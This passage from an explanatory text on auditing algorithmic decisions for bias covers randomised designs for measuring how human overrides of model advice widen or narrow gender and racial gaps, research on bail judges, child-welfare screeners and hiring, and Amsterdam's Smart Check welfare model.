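1. Run the model on every case, but let chance decide whether the decision-maker sees its advice.
2. Compare the groups, at the same reference qualification, under three arrangements: people alone, the model alone, and people shown its advice.
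3. Count the overrides in each direction for each group.

In this invented example, the warehouse company does so with equally qualified men and women.

| | Men invited | Women invited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters alone | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 10 points |
| Model alone | 50 of 100 | 46 of 100 | 4 points |
| Recruiters shown the model's advice | 56 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 14 points |

Recruiters who saw the model's advice produced a larger gap between men and women than either the recruiters or the model did alone. They rejected 2 of the 50 men the model recommended and invited 8 of the 50 it did not, a net gain of 6 men. They rejected 8 of the 46 women it recommended and invited 4 of the other 54, a net loss of 4 women. These overrides widened the gap in invitation rates from the model's 4 percentage points to 14.

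*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of design in a US court that randomised whether the judge saw a pretrial risk assessment. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and following the algorithm alone would have made them less accurate.

Decision-makers who see the model's advice in some cases may repeat its errors in the cases they decide without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute found that people who had worked with a biased system on a simulated medical task kept making its errors after its help stopped. An organisation with enough staff can avoid this problem by showing the advice to only some of them.

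### Selective overrides and borrowed bias

Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants whom its risk tool scored as low or moderate risk. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, in both accuracy and fairness, so banning all overrides would also have prevented these judges from improving on the algorithm.

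Overrides can also reduce a disparity. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied staff who screened calls about possible child maltreatment using a risk score. Following the score alone would have produced a 20-point gap between Black and white children in the share of calls sent on for investigation. The workers' decisions produced a 9-point gap. These raw rates do not account for differences in risk between the children, so they do not show which set of decisions was fairer. According to Arnold and colleagues, wider research on people using algorithms has found mixed effects on both accuracy and racial disparities.

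The opposite danger is that people follow a biased model too readily. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants of different races with comparable qualifications. Participants chose the groups at about equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the simulated AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too in up to 90% of cases. They were not making real hires, so professional recruiters might be more careful. Still, the result is a serious problem for any company that relies on a human reviewer to catch its model's bias.

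Both problems can occur in the same office, and the overall override rate will not distinguish them. If recruiters override 10% of the recommendations about men and 10% of those about women, they may still be adding men the system rejected and removing women it selected. An auditor needs to know the direction of each override and to see decisions made without the system's advice.

### Algorithms as discrimination detectors

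Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that using algorithms can make discrimination easier to find. A recruiter who rejects a woman may not know the real reason, and nobody can repeat the decision with a man's name on the file. With a model, an investigator can rerun the same file repeatedly, changing one detail each time. The investigator can also examine the developers' choices of label, inputs and training data. The argument depends on the law requiring organisations to keep the relevant records and let others inspect them.

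In the Smart Check project, the city measured its caseworkers' bias only because it needed a benchmark for the model. Without the project, it might never have learned that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men.

Access is the most obvious limit. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents at once, but in other investigations Lighthouse had spent more than a year fighting for similar material. Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias. Even in Amsterdam, the journalists had to trust totals the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

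Replaying a model also shows only how it treats the inputs it receives. It would not have exposed the bias in the health-cost tool, which never used race and whose bias came from the label it was trained to predict.

Finding a bias does not ensure that anyone corrects it. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant quoted in the Pulitzer Center story, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, and pointed out that Amsterdam had made no systematic attempt to correct its caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
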